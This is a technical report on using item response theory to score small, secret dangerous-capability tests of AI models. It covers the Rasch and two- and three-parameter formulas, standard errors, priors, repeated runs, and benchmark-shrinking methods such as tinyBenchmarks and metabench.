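# Item response theory for small and adaptive dangerous-capability tests

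## Small hazard tests and the item response model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists and statisticians developed for scoring examinations. The models assign each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and use the two to calculate the probability of a correct answer. An examiner who already knows the difficulties can estimate someone's ability from fairly few answers, and can compare two people who answered different questions. Examinations such as the GRE use such methods. In the mid-2010s, researchers began applying IRT to AI models, often to save money on very large benchmarks. More recently, some have applied it to tests for dangerous capabilities, which are already small.

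### Why hazard tests stay small

A dangerous-capability test, or hazard test, measures whether an AI model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly raise a person's ability to cause severe harm. The developer then measures the model's performance on proxy tasks to see whether it is getting close to that threshold. The tasks have to be proxies because it would be unethical to let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help. A tester can instead check whether the chatbot passes a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Other proxies are free-form questions, agent tasks, in which the model works through a job with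 software tools, and trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

The sets of questions and tasks, which from here on are all "items", tend to be short. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November 2026 with a model whose weights anyone can download, covers four tests of biological knowledge:

- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 200 items;
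- the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with 107 usable items, because the other 172 need images;
- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), with 100;
- World-Class Biology, with 96.

Two agent tasks on DNA design have ten items each. Tests of hacking ability are also small. The agent results in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) come from 40 public hacking challenges, 12 private exploit templates and 10 virtual machines to break into.

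Hazard tests are small partly because experts have to write the items. A useful virology item is about laboratory trouble that only people who have done the work know how to fix, so virologists have to write it and other virologists have to check it. Measuring how well humans do costs still more. For *ABC-Bench*, the source of the two DNA tasks, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of programming in Python. They paid the biologists $200 per finished task. The biologists spent 175 hours on three tasks, which produced between 9 and 13 usable scores for each.

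Secrecy also keeps these tests small. An item that closely matches a step in making a weapon may be dangerous to publish, and once public it can end up in the training data of later models. Meta sorts its biological tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills and private ones on high-risk skills. For its private tests, outside experts replaced the dangerous organisms with milder relatives that behave similarly in the laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish the results, risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Some developers withhold results entirely. All this makes it hard for testers to pool their items, which might otherwise give them larger tests.

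Agent tasks are also slow to run. Each attempt at Reflection AI's DNA tasks could last two and a half hours. With ten items, three attempts per item and 13 AI models, a single task could take up to 975 hours of agent time. Reflection AI lists having only ten items per task as one limitation of its results.

How much does the small size hurt? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass/fail score as

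SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of items passed and n the number of items. For a model that passes half of 50 items this comes to √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. A 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the score is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. With ten items the standard error is 16 points. To halve it a tester needs four times as many items.

The formula treats the 50 items as a random draw from a much larger stock of possible ones. Hazard testers need to count the error from that draw because they want to know about virology or hacking in general, not just those 50 items. Running each item repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which items were drawn. In Miller's example, where the items range evenly from impossible to trivial, endless repetition removes two-thirds of the variance, which for 50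 items cuts the standard error from 7.1 points to 4.1.

Errors of this size matter for decisions. Meta's model scored 31.2% on HPCT, give or take 7.8 points, and the reference score for human experts is 31.0%, so the model could be clearly worse than the experts or clearly better. On the 1,273-question biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark, Meta's intervals are only about two points either way.

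### The response table and three formulas

A percentage score leaves out which items a model passed. Two AI models that each pass 50 of 100 items get the same score, even if one passed the 50 hardest and the other the 50 easiest. To use that information, a tester needs to know which items are hard, and can judge this from how other AI models did on them.

Item response theory starts with a table that has one row per AI model and one column per item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The largest such table on safety tests to date may be the one in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers up to 192 language models and 5,067 items from eight benchmarks. The researchers started with 5,255 items and dropped those with no usable answers and those on which every AI model got the same result, because identical results can't show differences between models. Reflection AI's results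 on HPCT would fill a much smaller table, with 13 rows and 100 columns. Reflection AI did not classify refusals on HPCT separately, so a 0 in that table could mean either that a model declined to answer or that it answered incorrectly.

Some structure is often visible by eye. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI, takes 50 models and 100 items from a public leaderboard and sorts the rows and columns by their totals. The passes crowd into one corner of the table and thin out towards the opposite one: strong models pass nearly everything, weak ones only the easy items. An item response model is a formula for that gradient. ("Model" now has two meanings, so "AI model" will mean the test-taker wherever there is room for doubt.)

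The simplest version has one parameter per item. If θ is the AI model's ability and b the item's difficulty, then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In the Rasch model, an AI model has a 50% chance of passing an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. Both are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7. So an AI model one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and one a logit below passes it 27% of the time.

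In the Rasch model, the odds of a pass are exp(θ − b), where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Dividing one AI model's odds by another's on the same item cancels b and leaves exp(θ₁ − θ₂). Where the formula fits the data, this ratio is the same on every item, which would let a tester compare AI models that took different items. Under the Rasch model, the number of passes also carries all the information about ability. Once the tester knows that an AI model passed 30 items out of a particular set of 50, knowing which 30 adds nothing.

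That last property is a strong one, and real items often don't behave that way. A badly worded item may be nearly a coin toss for everybody, while a good one may separate AI models that are close together. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of passing rises more steeply around the item's difficulty when a is larger. A negative a would mean that stronger test-takers fail more often, usually because of a mistake in the item, such as a wrong answer key.

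The three-parameter model allows for guessing. On a question with four options, an AI model with no relevant knowledge still passes about a quarter of the time. The guessing floor, c, puts that in:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a floor above zero, b no longer marks an even chance. It marks the point halfway between the floor and certainty.

Four invented items show what each parameter does. The last three each differ from the baseline in one parameter only.

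| Item | a | b | c | Chance at θ = 0 | Chance at θ = 1 | Chance at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Harder | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| More discriminating | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Four-choice | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Two AI models with abilities 0 and 2 differ by 46 percentage points in their chance of passing the baseline item. Doubling the item's discrimination widens the gap to 76 points. Adding the guessing floor to the baseline item instead narrows it to 35.

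How much the floor matters depends on the question format. WMDP has four options per question, so c is near 0.25. VCT and HPCT use a different format. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and a model passes only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Selecting at random gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand, so the two-parameter formula is probably close enough for tests in that format.

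All three formulas come from human testing. In 1952, the American psychometrician Frederic Lord set out a theory of test scores based on an underlying ability. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. The statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out the two- and three-parameter logistic versions, which appeared in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. They wrote for examiners who had many candidates and many questions.

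### Calibration, scoring and the zero of the scale

The first of IRT's two jobs is calibration, which means estimating every item's parameters from the response table. The abilities of the AI models in the table, called the calibration models, are also unknown at this stage, so the statistician looks for abilities and item parameters that together make the observed passes and failures likely. The result is an item bank, a set of items with a known difficulty and, depending on the formula, a discrimination and a guessing floor.

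Scoring comes later and is much easier. A new AI model answers some items from the bank, the item parameters stay fixed, and the only unknown is θ. For any candidate value of θ, the tester multiplies together the chance of a pass for every item the model passed and the chance of a failure for every item it failed:

L(θ) = ∏ P_i(θ)^(x_i) · (1 − P_i(θ))^(1 − x_i)

Here x_i is 1 for a pass on item i and 0 for a failure. The value of θ that makes this product largest is the ability estimate. (Some testers also build in a prior guess about θ, which keeps the estimate finite when a model passes everything or nothing.)

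Suppose the bank holds five Rasch items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a new AI model passes three of them. The ability estimate is the value of θ that makes these results most likely, which for Rasch items is where the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The five pass probabilities add up to 2.5 at θ = 0, 2.92 at θ = 0.5 and 3.01 at θ = 0.6, so the estimate is about 0.59. If every item were one logit harder, the same three passes would give an estimate of 1.59, but the percentage passed would still be 60%.

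Under the two-parameter formula, the ability estimate θ also depends on which items the model passed. Suppose two items have difficulty 0, one with discrimination 2 and the other with discrimination 0.5, and two AI models each pass a different item and fail the other. Both models score 50%, but the one that passed the more discriminating item gets an ability of 0.86 and the other gets −0.86. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that reporting θ instead of accuracy means adopting a different definition of capability, and that readers will misread the results unless they are told. That seems right, and it matters more for a hazard test, where a regulator or a safety board may have to act on the number.

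The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged for every pair, so the predicted chances don't change either. In the two- and three-parameter models the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations changes nothing observable. By convention, statisticians usually give the calibration models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the calibration population. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for hazard testing, shifts the abilities of the AI models in its panel so that their mean is zero.

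An ability figure is always relative to a particular set of AI models. The same model might have an ability of 1.6 on a scale based on small open models and below zero on one based on the strongest commercial models. Differences between abilities on one scale are meaningful, like differences in degrees Celsius, but an ability of 1.6 is not by itself evidence of danger. To connect the scale to a threshold, a tester needs a reference point on it, such as the ability that matches a reference score. The experts' reference score on HPCT is 31%, so with a calibrated bank, a tester could look for the θ at which the average chance of passing across all 100 items is 31%. The result would be rough, because the experts answered only the items closest to their own fields.

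### The argument for a short test

The argument for short tests is that items much easier or much harder than an AI model's ability add little. If a model fails a hard item and passes a slightly easier one, its ability probably lies between the two difficulties. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that a tester can pinpoint a model's capabilities with "a few highly informative items near the estimated ability boundary". They have large general benchmarks in mind, where shorter tests mostly save money. By their figures, running one AI model once through HELM, a broad suite of language tasks, takes more than 4,000 hours of GPU time. A hazard tester would benefit instead from fewer long agent runs and from exposing fewer secret items in each test. Perhaps the tester could also get a smaller error from the hundred items that exist.

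Spelled out for hazard tests, the argument has four premises.

1. Items differ greatly in how much information they carry about ability.
2. Testers can estimate the items' parameters from the AI models available.
3. Those parameters hold for the new AI model.
4. The items measure one ability, and once that ability is given, the answers are independent of one another.

Therefore a few well-chosen items give a precise estimate of the new model's ability.

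Choosing items is worthwhile only if Premise 1 holds. Statisticians measure an item's contribution by its Fisher information, which is how much its answer narrows the ability estimate at a given ability. If all items contributed about equally, a tester could draw them at random and do just as well. The best items must therefore contribute enough more than typical ones to make up for using few of them.

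Premise 2 concerns the response table. The formulas require a difficulty for every item, and usually a discrimination. Both can only be estimated from the answers of existing AI models that the tester can access. For a secret test, these are models whose developers or evaluators have agreed to run it, or models that the evaluators can download and run themselves.

Premise 3, which psychometricians call invariance, is that item parameters estimated on old AI models also hold for a new one. The new model was not in the calibration table, and it is often of interest because it may be more capable than every model that was. If the premise holds, an item that was two logits harder than another for last year's AI models is still two logits harder for the new one. A change in an item's parameters over time is called drift.

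Premise 4 has two parts. The first is that a single number, θ, is enough to describe how an AI model stands on the whole set, so that no model is strong on one group of items and weak on another in a way that θ misses. The second, local independence, permits the multiplication in the formula for L(θ). If several items share a background story and misreading it makes a model get them all wrong, the answers are not independent, and a tester who multiplies as if they were counts one mistake several times. World-Class Biology, for example, groups its 96 items into 46 scenario sets, some with as many as six related questions.

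If premise 1 is false, a short test is imprecise, and the standard error computed from the formulas will be large enough to show it. Failures of premises 2, 3 and 4 are harder to detect because the usual standard error assumes that the item parameters are known, that they apply to the new AI model, and that the answers are independent. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the reported standard error can be small even when the estimate is off by much more, and the new model's score may not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires checking how well the calibration went, how the items behave from one generation of AI models to the next, and the pattern of answers across items.

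## How much precision a few items can give

Suppose for now that all four premises hold and that the tester knows every item's parameters exactly. The likely error of a short test then depends only on those parameters and the model's ability, so the tester can calculate it for any plausible ability before running any items. Real tests will usually be less precise, because errors in the item parameters add to this error.

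### Information and the standard error

The statistician Ronald Fisher defined the information that data carry about an unknown quantity as, roughly, one divided by the variance of the best estimate. In IRT the unknown quantity is ability. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, gives the information from one item under the two-parameter formula as

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that a model of ability θ passes it. P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5, which is where the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. If a model has a 98% chance of passing an item, running the item will rarely teach the tester anything. The formula squares discrimination, so an item that is twice as steep carries four times as much information at its peak.

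Information adds up over the items in a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE(θ) = 1 / √( I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + Iₙ(θ) )

Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* has an example with five items and a test-taker whose true ability is 1.25. The difficulties run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the discriminations from 0.6 to 1.8. The items' information adds up to about 1.03, and about half of that comes from the item with the highest discrimination. The resulting standard error is 0.98. In six simulated sittings by the same test-taker, the ability estimates ranged from 0.28 to 1.86.

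Precision grows only with the square root of the number of items, as it does for a percentage score. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated 100 AI models taking tests of 25 to 1,000 items, and the spread of the ability estimates followed this rule closely.

With a guessing floor c, the information becomes

I(θ) = a² · (1 − P)/P · ( (P − c)/(1 − c) )²

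An item with a guessing floor always gives less information than the two-parameter formula gives for the same a and b, because the tester can't tell whether a pass came from ability or luck. With a floor, the most informative item has a difficulty slightly below the model's ability rather than equal to it.

### The best case for 10, 20 and 40 items

The table below gives standard errors calculated for this report from these formulas. They apply when every item is at its most informative for the model being tested, which no real test achieves.

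| Number of items | Rasch items (a = 1) | Steeper items (a = 2) | Four-choice items (a = 1, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A Rasch item gives at most 0.25 units of information about ability, so 20 of them give at most 5. The standard error is one over the square root of the information, so with 20 items it is at least 0.45. With 41 items, the number of tasks behind a cyber estimate for the AI model Kimi K3, the minimum would be 0.31. An item with discrimination 2 gives at most 1 unit, so ten of them can give as much information as 40 Rasch items.

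A one-in-four chance of guessing correctly cuts an item's peak information from 0.25 to about 0.15, so 100 four-choice items are worth about 62 items that nobody can guess. The Virology Capabilities Test loses much less, because its four-statement questions can be guessed only one time in 16. They peak at 0.22, and the loss for ten-statement questions is negligible. If difficulty and discrimination were the same, an item in this format would be worth about 40% to 60% more than a four-choice item from WMDP.

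These are peak values, and an item gives less information as ability moves away from its difficulty. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows the information from a single item.

| Item | Ability 2 below difficulty | 1 below | Equal | 1 above | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| a = 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| a = 2 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
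| a = 1, c = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

At two logits from its difficulty, the item with discrimination 2 gives about 0.07 units of information and the ordinary Rasch item about 0.11. The two are equally informative at about 1.7 logits, and beyond that the Rasch item gives more. Steep items are therefore risky when the tester has little idea of the model's ability, which may well be the case for a new frontier model. A tester who picks the 20 steepest items with difficulties near last year's ability level could get less information than from 20 ordinary ones.

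Four-choice items provide especially little information when they are too hard. A model two logits below such an item passes it about a third of the time, mostly by luck, and the item provides only 0.03 units of information. Hazard testers often want hard items because they worry about expert-level help, but hard multiple-choice items provide very little information about a model that is not yet near that level.

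Real items can differ this much in discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter formula to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, using results from about 6,500 language models. The average discrimination was 1.93 for high-school government and politics and 0.16 for high-school mathematics. Their formula includes an extra factor of 1.702, so in the notation used here the averages are about 3.3 and 0.27. An item's information would peak at 2.7 with the first value and 0.02 with the second. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero.

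So items can differ greatly in information, as premise 1 requires. But the mathematics items were also very hard for these models, with a median difficulty more than two standard deviations above the average ability. They may be flat mainly because few of these models could solve them. If so, they might look steep when tested on stronger models.

### What an error of 0.45 means in practice

At best, 20 Rasch items give a standard error of 0.45 logits, so the 95% interval extends 0.88 logits either side of the ability estimate. On an item whose difficulty equals that estimate, the model's chance of passing could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

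Miller's formula for percentage scores gives almost the same answer, with a 95% interval of 28% to 72% for a model that passes 10 of 20 items. The two methods agree closely because, when all the items are equally hard and equally steep, an ability estimate is just the percentage score on another scale, so the logit scale adds no precision by itself.

For a hazard test, the distance to a threshold usually matters more than the interval. Suppose a developer has placed the threshold on the ability scale and wants to be 95% confident that a new model is below it. With a standard error of 0.45, the estimate has to be at least 0.74 logits below the threshold. A model at that level would pass 32% of items whose difficulty is at the threshold, compared with 50% for a model at the threshold. If the estimate is any closer, the developer can't have that confidence after 20 items, even in the best case.

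Comparing two AI models takes a larger gap because both estimates have errors. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, give the probability that model 1 is better than model 2 as

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ( (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the hats mark estimates. If both standard errors are 0.45 and the estimates are one logit apart, this comes to 94%. Twenty well-matched items would therefore usually separate a model that passes half of some set of items from one that passes 73% of it, but not from one that passes 60%.

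Much smaller errors appear in the literature. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) stops a test once its calculated standard error is down to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items, this took 41 items on average. An error of 0.1 requires a total information of about 100, or 2.4 per item, which is nearly ten times the Rasch maximum, so the items' discriminations must be around 3 or higher. Part of the difference comes from the unit. If the calibration models differ widely and the scale sets their standard deviation to 1, ordinary items appear to have high discriminations. An error of 0.1 on that scale is small compared with the spread of the models, but it may not be small in logits.

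The calculated error was also too low on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 should miss the true ability by 0.08 on average. Li and colleagues compared the short-test estimates with abilities estimated from the whole item bank and found an average miss of 0.157 on HellaSwag, about twice as much. The average miss was 0.155 on WinoGrande with 70 items, and 0.064 on TruthfulQA with 48, which is roughly what the formula predicts. If anything, the comparison should understate the short test's error, since its answers are also part of the whole-bank estimate. Errors in the item parameters could explain the excess, and so could the different estimation methods used for the short test and the whole bank. Hazard testers rarely have thousands of spare items to check against, so they might never notice a discrepancy like this.

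### What IRT adds when the items are fixed

A tester with 100 secret virology items will often run all of them on every model, so there are no items to select. Under the Rasch model, the number of passes already contains all the information the responses give about ability. Switching from percentages to Rasch abilities therefore can't change the order of two models that took the same 100 items, or make the comparison between them more certain. With the items fixed, precision can improve only if the items differ in discrimination.

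Under the two-parameter formula, the ability estimate is the value of θ at which

Σ aᵢ Pᵢ(θ) = Σ aᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 for a pass on item i and 0 for a failure. Each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. A percentage score gives a nearly random item the same weight as a very revealing one, and the two-parameter estimate largely ignores the first.

Difficulty does not appear on the right-hand side, so when two models take the same items, a pass on the hardest item earns no more credit than a pass on the easiest one with the same discrimination. Difficulty does matter when models take different items, as they do in the adaptive tests in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). That paper lists difficulty as one reason why ability differs from accuracy, and says that passing an easy item affects the estimate differently from passing a hard one. Li and colleagues describe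 two models that both score 83.3% on WinoGrande but have abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher ability did better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating.

How much the weighting helps depends on how unequal the discriminations are. For items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, weighting is worth as much as multiplying the number of items by

mean(a²) / (mean a)²

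An invented test has 20 matched items, ten with discrimination 2 and ten with 0.5. An ability estimate based only on the number of passes has a standard error of 0.36. Weighting each pass by the item's discrimination reduces it to 0.31, and the ratio of the two variances is 1.36. The ten high-discrimination items alone give a standard error of 0.32. A tester could therefore drop the other ten with almost no loss of precision, and the estimate would still be more precise than one based on the number of passes on all 20.

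In the same example, the ten steep items give a slightly less precise result than the weighted full set. If the parameters are right, leaving items out never adds information, so a selected subset can't be more precise than the full set weighted well. Selection does save time and keeps the unused secret items from being exposed.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how much weighting helps in practice. They split each of five benchmarks into random halves, ranked the AI models on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. On WinoGrande the rank correlation was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. On HellaSwag it was 0.994 and 0.996. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how consistency grows with test length, switching to ability was equivalent to lengthening the tests by a factor of 1.4 to 3.1, depending on the benchmark. This figure is rough because the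 formula is meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. The item parameters were also estimated from more than 3,000 models, and some of the gain probably comes from the allowance for guessing. Still, the result suggests that a hazard tester with good item parameters could get the equivalent of a noticeably longer test without writing new items.

Knowing the items' difficulties helps when the tester treats the items as a sample from a larger pool, because the tester can then correct for a sample that is harder or easier than the pool. In Miller's example, where the items range evenly from impossible to trivial, this correction would reduce the standard error of the score by 18% if the Rasch model held exactly (this report's calculation). The correction matters less when every model takes the same items, because a hard sample lowers all their scores.

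### When a model passes everything or nothing

On a short test, a model may well pass every item or none, and L(θ) then has no maximum. If a model passes 20 out of 20 items, a higher ability always makes that result more likely, so the best estimate is infinity. If it fails all 20, the best estimate is minus infinity.

Software usually avoids this with a prior, a distribution of the abilities considered plausible before the test. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on the average ability of the calibration models. When a model passes or fails every item, the estimate is finite only because of the prior, and its value depends on how wide the prior is. Suppose a model passes 20 Rasch items that all have difficulty 0. The most plausible ability works out to 2.1 with a prior standard deviation of 1, 3.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and 4.7 with a standard deviation of 5, the value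 used in Balkır and colleagues' ranking method. Li and colleagues estimate their whole-bank abilities without a prior, using a corrected form of maximum likelihood. That estimator would give 3.7 in this example.

Reporting a bound would be more honest. If a model fails all 20 items, then with 95% confidence it has less than a 14% chance of passing an item of that difficulty, which puts its ability at least 1.8 logits below the items. If the items are as hard as the threshold, that may be all a safety board needs to know. Twenty passes likewise show that the model is at least 1.8 logits above the items, but not how far above.

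The prior affects ordinary results too, by pulling every estimate towards its mean. For example, a model whose true ability is two logits above the calibration average might pass 10 of 20 Rasch items at exactly its level. Without a prior, its estimated ability is 2. With a prior centred on the calibration average and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate falls to about 1.7. The reported standard error also shrinks, from 0.45 to 0.41, so the result looks more precise even though it is further from the truth. With ten items, the prior moves the estimate nearly twice as far.

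A prior that pulls high scores toward the calibration average is often sensible for a school examination, since very high scores are partly luck. In hazard testing it errs in the dangerous direction, because it makes models well above that average look weaker than they are, and those models most need accurate measurement. A wide prior avoids most of the problem but makes estimates from very short tests vary more.

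### Repeated runs and additional items

A tester who can't get more items can run each one several times, but this averages out only the run-to-run noise, so the benefit levels off. In Miller's example, running each item twice removes a third of the total variance compared with a single run, four runs remove half, and six remove five-ninths, when the most that any number of runs could remove is two-thirds.

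The benefit of repeated runs has been much smaller on real coding tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 AI models, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most. The experiment used a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. Higher temperatures would leave more noise for repetition to remove.

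Agent tasks show a similar pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so repeated attempts could add information on only the other 35.

In the item response formulas, a 50% chance of passing can mean either that the model passes half its runs on each item of that difficulty, or that it always passes half of these items and always fails the other half. With one run per item, the data look the same. But a tester who enters five runs on each of 20 items as if they were 100 separate items will calculate a standard error of 0.20 instead of 0.45. In the second case the smaller figure is wrong, because repeat runs of an item add no information.

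Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made confidence intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should be. If the runs in the 20-item example were as similar as theirs, the true standard error after five runs would be about 0.40. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because part of the similarity in their data comes from differences in problem difficulty, which an item response model already accounts for. Takayama and Shimizu account for the dependence between runs by treating all responses to one item as a single cluster when they calculate the error in ability.

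Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In one of Miller's examples, with true/false questions, it removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. A better method is to use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, these probabilities needed fewer items than pass/fail answers to reach the same precision. However, many developers don't expose them, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single probability to use.

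Adding more items is therefore the better choice when a tester can get them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in an MMLU experiment to differences between items. Its method for allocating a fixed budget adds items first and differently worded prompts only afterwards.

Hazard tests differ from MMLU in that a new item is very expensive. Zhou and colleagues account for this cost and find that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one run. Five runs per problem are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. An expert-written virology question probably costs far more than 88 times as much as a single chatbot answer. Even then, there is little reason to go much beyond five runs, which already give most of the available benefit. For agent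 tasks that take hours, each run costs more, so the ideal number of runs is lower.

Repeated runs are more useful for checking individual items. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on older and newer versions of two small language models. For one of the models, a comparison using a single run per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the noise. Three runs would be enough for fairly reliable pass rates on individual questions.

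Zhou and colleagues' result implies that, for their median model, unlimited repetition removes as much variance from the ability estimate as making the test 34% longer. On a 20-item test, that is about seven more items.

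## Shrinking a large benchmark to a fixed short test

Most of the evidence that a few items can stand in for many comes from large public benchmarks. Leaderboards publish which models passed which items, so researchers can pick a small subset, hide the results on the other items, and check how well the subset predicts the full score. A fixed short test gives every model the same subset.

### How tinyBenchmarks picks 100 items

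In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT to predict scores, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used it to rank AI models or study individual items. They collected 395 language models' answers to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which contain about 29,000 items. They used about 296 of the models for calibration and the other 99 to test the method.

They began by fitting a two-parameter model that gives each AI model several abilities instead of one:

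P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁θ₁ + … + α_dθ_d) + β))

Each θ is one of the AI model's abilities, each α is how much the item depends on that ability, and β sets the item's overall difficulty. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted answers they held back.

After this step, each item has a set of α values and a β. Items with similar values should behave alike, so in the second step the researchers used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the items into 100 groups. They kept the item closest to the centre of each group and weighted it by the group's share of the benchmark, so an item whose group makes up 3% of the benchmark counts for 3% of the score.

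A new AI model then answers only these 100 items. The weighted share that it passes is already an estimate of its full score. The answers also give an estimate of its abilities, from which the formula predicts its chance of passing each item it never saw. That leads to a second estimate:

predicted score = (n/N) · (share passed of the n items run) + (1 − n/N) · (average predicted chance on the rest)

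On MMLU, where n is 100 and N about 14,000, the observed answers make up less than 1% of this second estimate. Nearly all of it depends on the formula being right. The weighted score doesn't need the formula to predict anything, but it is noisy when n is small. So the final estimate, called gp-IRT, mixes the two, and the weighted score gets the share

λ = b² / (b² + σ²/(4n))

Here σ² is the variance of the answers and b is the typical error of the formula's predictions. The researchers measured b by fitting the formula to half of the calibration models and predicting the other half. If b is 3 percentage points and σ² is 0.2, the weighted score gets 64% of the weight with 100 items and 31% with 25.

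With 100 items per benchmark, the best versions of the method estimated the full score with an average error of about 2 percentage points. On MMLU, the error was below 4 points for all but one of the 99 test models. When the researchers calibrated on older models and tested on ones released in the following weeks, the average error on MMLU was still 1.9 points. With 100 random items, the score of a model that passes 60% of MMLU would have a standard error of 4.9 points, which corresponds to an average error of 3.9 points. Reducing that average error to 1.9 points would take about four times as many random items.

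Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance. Grouping items by the raw pattern of passes and failures worked much worse on these models, while grouping by IRT parameters lost only a little accuracy. They expected larger errors for models that fail simple items and pass complicated ones, and for models far more capable than those in the calibration set. They advised updating the items and parameters from time to time.

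### metabench and the random baseline

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) doubted that 395 AI models were enough to fit a formula with up to 15 abilities, because the parameters would far outnumber the models. They used the same six benchmarks, but with more than 5,000 models and a single ability for each benchmark. They cut the 28,632 items to 858 in three stages.

The first stage removed items on which models' results barely differed, items that more than 95% of models passed, and items whose results barely correlated with the total score. In the second stage, the researchers drew 10,000 random subsets from each benchmark, fitted a curve that predicts the full score from the subset score, and kept the subset with the smallest error on models not used to fit the curve. This left 350 items per benchmark. The researchers fitted item response models only after these two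 stages, and in the last stage they kept the items with the most Fisher information at different points along the ability range.

The final 858 items are just under 3% of the original number, or 143 per benchmark on average. They reproduce the individual benchmark scores with a root-mean-square error of 1.24 points and the average over all six with an error of 0.58. (The root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight. The average miss was 0.97 points on MMLU, about half that of tinyBenchmarks.)

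With 200 items or fewer per benchmark, the typical random subset predicted the full score with an error below 3 points, after a fitted curve converted subset scores into full scores. The 858 chosen items did better than the best of 10,000 random sets of the same size, so selection helps, but an ordinary random draw already achieved most of the accuracy. Kipnis and colleagues concluded that few items are useless and that much of the information in them overlaps. They also built a second short test that shares no items with the first, for people who need to test a model repeatedly.

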